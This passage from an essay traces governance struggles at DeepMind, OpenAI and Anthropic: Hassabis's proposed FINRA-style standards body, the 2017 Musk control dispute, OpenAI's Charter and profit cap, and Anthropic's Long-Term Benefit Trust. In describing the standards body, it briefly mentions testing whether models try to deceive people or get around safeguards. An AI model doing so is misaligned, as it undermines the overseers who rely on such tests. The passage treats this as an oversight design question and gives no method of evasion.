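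On August 5, 2026, Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of the lab without the chief executive title and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power towards Google's headquarters in California. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google disputed that and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

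Hassabis may well have wanted the change. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that nobody had pushed him out and that he preferred science to running a consumer business. Euronext's *Google shakes AI leadership DeepMind chief shifts role* reports a memo in which Pichai wrote that the new role would let Hassabis put his "full attention on actively shaping the future of AGI". On that view, Hassabis keeps his influence and has more time to exercise it.

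A voluntary change is still a problem for the argument, because trust built up over many years belongs to one person, who can tire of the job, fall ill or choose to work on curing diseases instead. Kavukcuoglu has worked at DeepMind since its early days and may share Hassabis's concerns, but nothing obliges Google to give his objections as much weight as Hassabis's. An independent board would also have depended on its members, but it would have had a rule for replacing them.

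Hassabis has not always relied on trust when he could have. Around 2019, over dinner in Silicon Valley, an OpenAI executive proposed that if either lab came close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should work together. The proposal was meant to stop either lab from cutting corners on safety, and it was the kind of personal understanding that Hassabis now recommends, but he preferred to go on alone. He may have had good reasons to distrust OpenAI, but if such understandings work only between people who already trust each other, they cannot do much about a race between rivals.

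### A standards body for every lab

In July 2026 Hassabis again asked for a formal structure, this time outside Google. On July 14, three weeks before he changed jobs, he published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay calling for an American standards body to test the most capable models. He describes AI companies as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and argues that their progress is outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology.

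His proposal is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The industry pays for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The new body would set benchmarks, and any lab whose model exceeded certain thresholds would count as a frontier lab. At first these labs would voluntarily share each new model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

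Hassabis told Axios that he wanted independent experts to hold a majority of the seats on the proposed watchdog, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that he had spent months privately briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs. He was still using personal relationships, now to build an institution that would not depend on them.

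The proposal does not directly contradict his view of trust. The 3-3-3 board would have restrained only DeepMind, so a competitor could have gone ahead with whatever the board refused to release. A body that covers every frontier lab removes much of that disadvantage, and executives can more easily accept a rule that also binds their rivals. But under the proposal, outsiders would check the work of people like Hassabis, which implies that trust between a scientist and his employer is not enough.

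The design still has weaknesses familiar from DeepMind's history. The labs would provide most of the money and, at first, help design the tests. Hassabis wants the body to develop its own secret tests later, so that labs cannot train their models to pass them. Until the tests became mandatory, a lab could also withdraw, as Google did from its term sheets. Choosing an overseer is also difficult. The Securities and Exchange Commission is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such a self-regulating body, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), but its expertise is in financial markets.

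Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power from the first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such an agency would remove the voluntary stage, take longer to set up and give more power to whichever government was in office. Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be operating before the end of 2026. Three days after he published the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

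The voluntary review and the later mandatory test both take place before release, so neither would apply to a model that a lab kept for its own use. The standards body also would not decide what a lab's owner or the military could do with a model that had passed. If Google built AGI and used it only internally, the body would have no clear right to intervene. The question the founders raised in 2013, of who should control AGI, would be left to Google and whatever survives of the original agreement.

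## The fight for control of OpenAI, its Charter and the profit cap, 2017 to 2019

In 2017, while DeepMind's founders were asking Google to share control of AGI, OpenAI's founders fell out over how to share control of it among themselves. The quarrel began with the price of computers. In June, Ilya Sutskever told Musk that researchers had learned to combine hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI systems, in a single experiment. Until then, having more money let a lab run more experiments, but not larger ones. Sutskever wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months.

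In July he estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, according to emails that OpenAI published in 2024. Google could afford that, but $10 billion was about 77 times the total donations that OpenAI's charity ever reported receiving.

In December 2016 Musk wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". After meeting him on July 13, 2017, Greg Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed. He soon proposed that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company in 2018, and turn into a government project at some unknown date. On August 11 OpenAI's program beat top players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches, and Musk called this "the triggering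 event" for the next step. By then at least three of the four leading founders favoured a for-profit company.

### The ownership table and the board

OpenAI's founders could not agree on how much of the company Musk should own. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk first asked for 90% and later softened his demand, but that it "always was a majority", DW reports. Brockman leaned towards an equal split.

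The most precise figures come from a table that Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's family office, sent him in September. It gave Musk 51.20% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, which left about 16% for employees. In The Verge's description of the exhibit, Birchall called it the table "that Ilya and Greg are proposing", so the 51.20% was an offer to Musk, not his demand. He apparently turned it down. When Brockman and Sutskever sent him a table for approval, probably the same one, he replied, "Guys, you are pushing too hard here." He may have objected to the size of their shares. In late August his aide Shivon Zilis had understood that each of them wanted a stake slightly more than a tenth the size of Musk's, and the table gave each more than a fifth.

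The founders expected the board to hold the real power. On September 13 Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and that the other three founders hold one seat each. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to 12 or 16 people as investors and independent members joined. His four seats would have given him 57% of the votes on the initial board of seven. If the board grew to 16, his share would fall to 25%, which he called his minimum.

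But the same email contained a rule that could have stopped the board from growing. All but one of the directors would have to approve each new member, so any two could block an appointment. Once Musk had filled two of his seats, he could have blocked every appointment and kept his majority for as long as he liked. He may not have noticed the problem, since he was writing after midnight and described himself as "super tired".

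*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces an August 28 email in which Zilis summarized Brockman and Sutskever's concerns for Musk. They could accept Musk having near full control at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. They also wanted an emergency override in case everyone else disagreed with him. Their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with power passing to a wider group after two or three years. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should urge the two men to start their own company.

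Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. Altman also testified that when Musk's co-founders asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit and recalling a conversation almost nine years old. Altman had also wanted to be chief executive, as Fortune (2026) notes. His point about the contract is more credible than the anecdote about Musk's children, because it fits the demand in Zilis's summary.

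Musk testified that his majority was meant to shrink quickly as more investors joined, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). So both sides agree that he described his control as temporary, but they differed over whether anything would oblige him to give it up.

Brockman testified that during the talks, at a meeting in August 2017, Musk stood up and stormed around the table, and that Brockman feared Musk would hit him. According to Piedmont Exedra, Brockman believed Musk then stopped his quarterly donations to pressure the others. The outlet dates the stop to 2018, but emails between Musk and Birchall show that it began in August 2017.

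### The email of September 20

For a few days in September, a deal looked close. On September 15, Birchall registered a public benefit corporation for the new business on Musk's instructions. Musk also wanted Brockman and Sutskever to promise to stay for two years and not to recruit OpenAI's employees if they later left. The two men were about to make a final commitment on September 19 when they changed their minds.

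The next day they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wanted to work with Musk so much, they wrote, that they were willing to give up their equity and make themselves "easily firable". But the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they feared he would keep that control whatever he intended now. Musk had argued that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that the company would matter more than any individual once it was on track to AGI, so leaving would not stop him.

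They were nearly as frank with Altman. They did not understand why he wanted the chief executive title so much, since his stated reasons kept changing, and they asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They also credited him with holding firm on long-term control when they had been ready to ignore the issue.

The two founders also admitted failings of their own. They had let the prospect of money in two or three years influence them, and had not pressed the question of control because their equity seemed good enough. They had also kept quiet because they were "afraid of harming the relationship". The businessmen Macaulay studied avoided detailed contracts for a similar reason. The friendship nearly led the two founders to accept terms that they thought could produce a dictator.

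Musk replied nine minutes later, telling them to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He would not fund OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. Within the hour he added that his earlier offer no longer stood. He later testified that they had gone back on an agreement and wanted as much of the company as possible for themselves. Their admission about money partly supports this, but in the same email they had offered to give up their equity.

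Altman wrote the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On September 22, Zilis reported to Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would need to guarantee they would stay. They believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions.

Altman had also told her that Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation had granted OpenAI $30 million that year, was "irked by the move to for-profit". Karnofsky had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but had made no firm commitment. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. If the offer was real, a donor was using money to hold OpenAI to its founding promise, but even $100 million would have covered only 1% of Sutskever's estimate.

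The ultimatum did not produce the commitment Musk wanted. Local News Matters (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer showed the jury evidence that Brockman and Sutskever never agreed to the two-year term or the limit on recruiting. Musk did not resume his quarterly donations, though he kept paying the rent.

### Tesla and Musk's departure

The founders still needed money, and around the start of 2018 they considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers worried about the offering's unintended effects, and Musk rejected it on January 31 because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

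In the same email Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". That day he named a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of AI work at Tesla, his car company, as possible paths, and said both could be pursued at once. OpenAI summarises his remark as a warning that it would fail unless it merged into Tesla, but he narrowed the choice to Tesla only on February 1, after hearing from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom he had hired away to Tesla in June 2017.

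Karpathy argued that OpenAI was burning cash and could not match Google's spending. If it published its research without being able to compete, Google could copy each advance and use it on a larger scale, so OpenAI might be helping the company it was meant to counterbalance. A new for-profit business would have to build a product, which would distract the researchers and expose them to pressure from investors. He suggested that OpenAI instead attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow", because Tesla already had cars, a supply chain and an onboard computer, and revenue from self-driving cars could pay for AI research.

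According to OpenAI, Musk offered an immediate budget of $1 billion that would rise exponentially, but the staff did not want to work at Tesla. Brockman and Sutskever had also pointed out in September that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission. Musk had tried to bring DeepMind into one of his companies in 2013, and this plan would likewise have put the lab under a single corporation headed by Musk. OpenAI had also irrevocably dedicated its property to charity, so it could not simply have given its technology to Tesla.

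Musk announced his departure in February 2018 and held a farewell meeting with the staff on the 20th. OpenAI said that Tesla's growing interest in AI gave him a conflict of interest (Fortune, 2019). This was true but left out the failed talks about control and his plans to recruit OpenAI's staff. In a text that February he told Zilis that he would "actively try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla". While a director of OpenAI, he had also hired Karpathy, and in October 2017 he told a Neuralink co-founder that he had "no problem" with pitches to OpenAI's staff. These actions are hard to reconcile with a director's duty of loyalty to the organisation. Musk answered on the witness stand that people should be free to work where they want.

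Musk's resignation from the board was handled as informally as the founding had been. On March 25, more than a month after the farewell meeting, Zilis reminded him that he was "still technically on the board" and drafted a one-line resignation for him to send to Altman.

### Shivon Zilis's position

Zilis, a venture capitalist, came to OpenAI independently of Musk. Brockman offered her the job of chief operating officer in the lab's early days, but she preferred to advise it without pay for ten hours a week. She met Musk there and later worked for three of his companies. During the 2017 talks she carried messages between him and the others because, as she testified, they were "kind of bad at speaking together sometimes". *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) describes her as a go-between whom both sides used.

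After Musk left, she asked him whether he would prefer her to "stay close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing" or begin to dissociate herself. He chose the former, and she then sent him updates on OpenAI's fundraising, research and board candidates. Some of this was hardly secret, since Altman also kept Musk informed and asked for his advice. But OpenAI's leaders were confiding in her, and she had told Musk, a would-be competitor, that she wanted "to do right by you".

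In March 2018 Altman was willing to have her on the board if she would step down once she had a conflict of interest. She thought it best "not to join for now and be an ambiguous advisor". She testified that she became a director in 2020. OpenAI (2019) lists her as a director in its announcement of March 11, 2019, but Altman's draft from five days earlier names Sue Yoon instead. OpenAI may have edited the list later, and her testimony is more reliable.

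Shivon Zilis's conflict of interest grew while she was on OpenAI's board. She had twins with Musk in 2021, and they agreed to keep his paternity confidential. She told Altman and Brockman that he was the father in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it. The board considered the matter and let her stay. She testified that she did not discuss her board work with Musk. Altman continued to rely on her as an intermediary. When Musk complained by text that October about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation, Altman asked her how to reply.

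She left in 2023 after Musk started his own AI company, xAI. Her votes do not suggest that she acted as his agent, since she approved the 2023 agreement with Microsoft that he later attacked in court. But for about a year the other directors did not know of her relationship with Musk, so they could not take it into account.

### The Charter, clause by clause

In the weeks after Musk left, OpenAI finished its Charter, a statement of principles. Altman sent Musk a draft on April 2, 2018. Musk replied "Sounds fine", and OpenAI published it on April 9. Some of the Charter came from the recent arguments. In January, Brockman had told Musk that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity" and that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

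The OpenAI Charter begins with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and counts that mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps someone else achieve it. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The draft had referred to "creative work". A system that excelled at research and design but could not do physical jobs might have met the draft's definition but not the final one.

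In the Charter's "Broadly distributed benefits" section, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". This turned Brockman and Sutskever's objection to Musk into a general rule, but gave no details about boards or votes. OpenAI also accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. It expected to need substantial resources and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders.

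The second principle, on long-term safety, contains the most unusual promise. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. So it committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

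OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether a rival was ahead, shared its values and took safety seriously. If it believed the two labs were level, it could keep competing. In 2018 the obvious candidate was DeepMind, but OpenAI's founders had written months earlier that they feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they would probably not have considered his lab value-aligned. The rival would also have to accept the help. An OpenAI executive proposed a mutual version of this promise to Hassabis around 2019, and Hassabis declined.

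The third principle, "Technical leadership", instead gives OpenAI a reason to keep competing. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, and that work on policy and safety alone would not be enough. Someone can hold both views, but a lab that stays at the cutting edge contributes to the race it fears, and its staff will usually find it easier to believe they should keep competing than to believe they should stop.

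OpenAI promised under "Cooperative orientation" to work with other institutions and provide public goods. In 2018 those goods included publishing most of its research, but OpenAI expected to publish less over time because of safety and security concerns.

Hardly anyone could have enforced the Charter. People protected by a fiduciary duty can normally sue over a breach, but nobody can sue on behalf of humanity. A rival lab that qualified for OpenAI's help under the Charter had no contract to enforce. State attorneys general could hold the charity to its legal purpose, but the certificate of incorporation then in force did not mention the Charter or AGI. That left the OpenAI nonprofit's directors, who could order the staff to comply but could also rewrite the Charter, which contains no rule about how to amend it. In 2026 Altman published new principles that place less emphasis on a future AGI,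 according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### How the profit cap worked

The Charter's reference to substantial resources was deliberate. By March 2018 Altman was designing an investment with a capped return. Zilis told Musk that four or five large companies were interested even if their returns were capped at 50 times their money, apparently because they wanted access to the technology. On August 31 Altman sent Musk a term sheet for a limited partnership, later named OpenAI LP. OpenAI announced the partnership on March 11, 2019.

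The nonprofit ran the business as general partner, while investors and employees were limited partners. The term sheet warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI could reinvest all its cash and had no obligation to make a profit. The nonprofit directors' duties would "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners". Delaware law allows partners to agree to such terms, so an investor could not easily sue the board for putting the mission first. Altman later told Musk that the board could cancel all the equity if safety required it.

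Investors and employees also signed agreements that the partnership's obligation to the Charter "always comes first", even if they lost some or all of their stake. This gave the Charter more legal weight than a public statement alone, but it mainly protected a board that chose to follow the Charter. OpenAI has not published the agreements in full, so it is unclear whether a limited partner could have sued a board that ignored the Charter, and few investors would have wanted to.

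Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership at one time, which meant at most three on a board of eight. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. Altman told Musk that he planned to take no equity so that he would be "completely unconflicted".

The published rules covered stakes in OpenAI's partnership but not directors' other interests. Reid Hoffman was a director, and his charitable foundation was one of the first investors. He would not profit personally from its gains but would have some reason to want them. Altman and Brockman had financial interests in Helion, a fusion energy company from which OpenAI later considered buying power. Zilis testified that they disclosed these interests and did not vote, though the proposal still troubled her.

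OpenAI set the cap for its first investors at 100 times their investment and expected lower multiples in later rounds. If someone invested an amount I with a cap of m, and the stake would otherwise have paid V, then

investor's return = the smaller of V and m × I

nonprofit's excess = V − m × I, if that is above zero.

TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which could return at most $1 billion to the investor. If the stake earned $1.5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $500 million. The table also shows the result under the 50-fold cap that Altman had considered a year earlier.

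| What a $10 million stake would have paid | Investor receives (100-fold cap) | Nonprofit receives (100-fold cap) | Nonprofit receives (50-fold cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | $0 | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $500 million |
| $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | $9.5 billion |

Below the cap, an investor in OpenAI had the same financial incentives as an investor in any startup. A hundredfold return over ten years requires growth of about 58% a year, which very few investments achieve. DeepMind's early investors made about 51 times their money when Google bought it, so a cap like OpenAI's would not have reduced their return. Vice called the caps "extremely modest".

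The cap makes more sense if AGI is worth as much as the founders believed. OpenAI expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees, so almost all the gains would go to the nonprofit, as in the last row of the table. The cap was therefore a promise about an extreme outcome. Investors gave up little by accepting it in 2019, when that outcome seemed remote, but they would have much more reason to ask for its removal as OpenAI approached it. The directors who could agree to remove the cap also ran the charity that would lose the money. OpenAI ended the cap in 2025.

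### Adaptation or first step away

OpenAI presents the partnership as a way to keep its mission despite the cost of computing. Computing was expensive for OpenAI, which had to pay market rates while Google and other large companies owned their data centres, and nobody had found a way to raise billions of dollars in gifts. Musk wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He had supported a for-profit company in 2017, and Zilis conceded in court that she knew of no promise to remain a nonprofit or to avoid setting up a for-profit subsidiary. The charity still controlled the business, and the partnership had no duty to make a profit, so in that narrow sense OpenAI was still "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns", as Musk had written in 2015.

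Critics thought OpenAI was abandoning its principles as a charity. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) wrote that it had "apparently switched sectors willy-nilly". Brockman had judged such a change more harshly in a private 2017 note, quoted by PC Gamer. He wrote that the founders could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie". The founders assured Musk of their support for the nonprofit that September, and Altman was working on the capped investment about six months later. The assurances were therefore worth little, but the change does not prove that they were dishonest, because Brockman had told Musk in January that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", which left room for failure.

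OpenAI also reserved more freedom in public than in the draft Altman showed Musk. The final announcement added that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". In it, OpenAI said it was focusing "exclusively" on new technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make a return once it had created safe AGI. It left out the draft's line about being open to earning money from licensing in the meantime. Yet five days before the announcement, Altman had told Musk that he was discussing a multibillion-dollar investment, and Microsoft invested that July.

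The need for computing power justifies raising money from investors, but not setting a cap so high that it would rarely apply, or including less about commercial plans in the announcement than in the draft. Because the nonprofit had control, "adaptation" is the fairer description of the structure as it stood in March 2019. The partnership also gave about 100 employees and a growing group of investors a financial stake in OpenAI's commercial success, so they could lose money if the directors put safety first. They had signed away much of their right to sue the board, but employees could still threaten to resign and investors could still refuse to fund the next round.

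## Anthropic's founders, first funders and Trust, 2020 to 2023

Less than two years after OpenAI announced its profit cap, a group of its employees left to start a competitor. Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, led the group. His sister Daniela, the vice president of safety and policy, ran the exit negotiations. Seven of them founded Anthropic at the start of 2021. By June, at least eleven former OpenAI employees had joined, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

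### Why they left

The founders first explained the move as a matter of focus. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela said the seven wanted to make "a focused research bet" with a small group of people who agreed about AI and its safety. They planned to train large language models and do safety research on them. Dario added that they had been making this bet inside a larger organisation and wanted an organisation that made every strategic decision with the bet in mind. Neither of them criticised OpenAI.

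The Decoder reports that Dario has since said more bluntly that he left because he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, not because of technical disagreements. Microsoft's investment may also have contributed. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a press report in which two people familiar with the split said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

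The most detailed account, a 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin that To Vima republished, is less flattering to everyone. Based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, it describes years of quarrels over power and credit, and some over safety. In 2017 Greg Brockman suggested that OpenAI could sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Dario thought selling it to Russia and China was tantamount to treason, and he considered quitting.

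After Musk left in 2018, Dario agreed to stay if Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman promised they wouldn't be. Dario then learned that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they thought he was doing a bad job. In 2020 Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him, and named another executive as his source. Daniela called in the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said it.

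The founders' explanation could still be true despite those quarrels. Dario thought OpenAI might build AGI, so it mattered to him whether its chief executive kept his word. When Altman came to his house to ask him to stay, Dario said that to stay he would have to report directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Reporting to the board would have given him more power, but also let him raise safety concerns without going through Altman.

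In his last weeks he wrote a memo that contrasted "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo is good evidence that the mission mattered to him, though an executive leaving after a feud has an obvious reason to describe the feud as a difference of principle.

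### Siblings, housemates and colleagues

The Amodeis had shared a house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco with Holden Karnofsky. His organisation, Open Philanthropy, disclosed his ties to the family when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. Daniela married Karnofsky the year before she joined OpenAI. Once she joined, he was a director who was supposed to oversee safety at OpenAI while his wife and brother-in-law worked there. Hagey and Jin do not describe him taking part in the quarrels. He left OpenAI's board in 2021 and joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policies.

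Most of the founders had also worked together before, and several of the seven knew one another from physics. Dario and fellow founder Chris Olah had both been at Google Brain. In 2016 they wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems can go wrong by accident, with Paul Christiano and others. Christiano, another of the housemates, later became one of the first people with power over Anthropic's board.

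These ties made it easier for a group to leave together during the pandemic, when the founders could only meet outdoors, six feet apart. The ties also put a brother and sister in the company's two top jobs.

### The first two rounds

Anthropic (2021) announced its first large investment, a $124 million Series A round, on May 28, 2021. The amount was nearly as much as OpenAI's charity received in donations in its history. Jaan Tallinn led the round. He was an early investor in DeepMind and had argued with Dario and Karnofsky about the dangers of AGI in 2011. Dustin Moskovitz also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, who had attended DeepMind's safety board meeting at SpaceX. The other named investors were the businessman James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit.

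Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, was in charge of giving away Moskovitz's money through Open Philanthropy, and Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors. This close financial tie does not show that Karnofsky arranged the investment. Moskovitz was already an obvious person to ask to invest, because Altman had wanted him on OpenAI's board in 2015.

Anthropic had around 40 employees when it raised $580 million in its second round, in April 2022. It announced that Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, and that his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh took part alongside Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. FTX contributed about $500 million, or 71% of the total raised across both rounds.

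FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, so when the exchange went bankrupt that November, the lawyers collecting money for its customers took over roughly 8% of the lab but had no say in running it. They sold the stake in two batches in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer in the first sale was an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi.

Tallinn had hoped that investors who worried about safety would displace those who didn't. Bankman-Fried had seemed to be that kind of investor, but within two years part of his stake belonged to a foreign state. His shares carried no votes, and this protected Anthropic better than his opinions did, because the next owner of the shares might not hold the same opinions.

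### The disputed promise about the frontier

According to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Dario gave Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had also committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen had the same impression. The post describes this as Anthropic's "vibe around 2022" but "not a hard public commitment".

Dario said something similar but weaker in public. In the 2022 Future of Life Institute interview, he said Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead", building models much bigger than other labs' or stirring up excitement about the latest advances, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". For a while the company acted accordingly. It had a version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023, months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

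The argument began in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3. The launch announcement said the models set "new industry benchmarks" and claimed that the largest, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests. One critic, commenting on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post defending the release, compared the announcement with what Moskovitz remembered and accused Anthropic's staff of lying.

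The company's defenders replied that the case rested on a few people's impressions and an offhand line in a blog post. They also argued that a model slightly better than its rivals does not "meaningfully" advance the frontier. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had told other investors it hoped to get so far ahead that competitors could not catch up. One reply was that both statements could be true, because a lab can build the best model without releasing it. If so, the promise would not have slowed the race among labs to build more capable models.

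By June 2024, Anthropic had not clarified what it had committed to, an omission criticized in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. In announcing the Trust, Anthropic had argued more generally that effective safety research depends on building frontier models and that commercial success helps pay for them. This is a good reason to stay close to the frontier, but it does not explain why a safety lab would need to advance it. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy does not settle the matter either, because it ties safeguards to what a model can do and does not forbid Anthropic to overtake its rivals.

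Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and had no evident reason to invent the promise, so he probably believed he had heard one. It is less certain that Dario meant to make one. Two people could easily agree to such a sentence and later disagree about "meaningfully", "frontier" or "launch", the lack of clarity Gibbons and Henderson warned about. If Dario promised it in those words, Anthropic kept the promise in 2022 and has since dropped it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarises the core business plan in the company's stock market filing as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI.

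### How the Trust gained its seats

Anthropic's founders put their main promise about control in writing. The 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic and its lawyers then looked for weaknesses in the design. The result was the Long-Term Benefit Trust ("the Trust"), which Anthropic wrote into its certificate of incorporation in May 2023, when it closed a $450 million round with investors including Google.

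The founders wanted more than the duties of a public benefit corporation, whose directors only have to balance profit and mission. Daniela had said in 2022 that this legal form ensured the mission would take priority if the two conflicted. Anthropic later acknowledged that the form makes directors answerable only to stockholders.

The Trust holds all the company's Class T shares, which have almost no investment value but carry the right to elect and remove some directors. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and must use their powers to make the company balance profit with its mission. The Trust is legally a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries.

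The Trust's share of the board grew in three stages. Under the certificate, the last stage would begin on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money so quickly that the last stage began in November 2024. This was a clever design, because faster fundraising brought outside control sooner.

AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI companies' safety practices, obtained the certificate from the state of Delaware in 2024. According to its post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, at least 75% of the board must approve any amendment to the Trust's rights in the certificate. On a full board of five, that means four directors, so the Trust's directors could block an amendment once there were two of them.

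| Stage | Directors the Trust can elect | Directors other stockholders can elect | Can the Trust's directors block an amendment? | Can they win an ordinary vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | 1 | 4 | No | No |
| From July 2024 | 2 | 3 | Yes | No |
| From November 2024 | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

At the last stage, holders of preferred stock, the kind investors usually buy, elect one of the other two directors, and holders of common stock elect the second.

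Board appointments fell behind this timetable. In 2023 the board consisted of Dario, Daniela, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who had earlier run Yudkowsky's institute. The Trust was due to elect a fifth director that autumn, but Anthropic did not announce the Trust's choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Muehlhauser stepped down at the same time, and the Trust did not fill his seat immediately.

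The delay mattered because a right to elect directors doesn't affect board votes until someone uses it. Kreps was one of four directors and could not have outvoted the other three, two of whom were siblings. If the 75% rule counts only serving directors, those three could also have approved an amendment without him.

Even electing a majority of the board gives the trustees only indirect power. Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model the trustees consider dangerous. They can ask for information, though the company may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential data. They cannot forbid the release themselves, so they have to persuade the three directors they elected, or replace them with people who agree. Those directors can then outvote the other two and delay the release or dismiss the chief executive. This takes time, and a company in a hurry might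 release the model first.

Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme risks, for example by ensuring that the company's leaders had reasons to test future models carefully instead of rushing to be first. It did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

### How stockholders could change it

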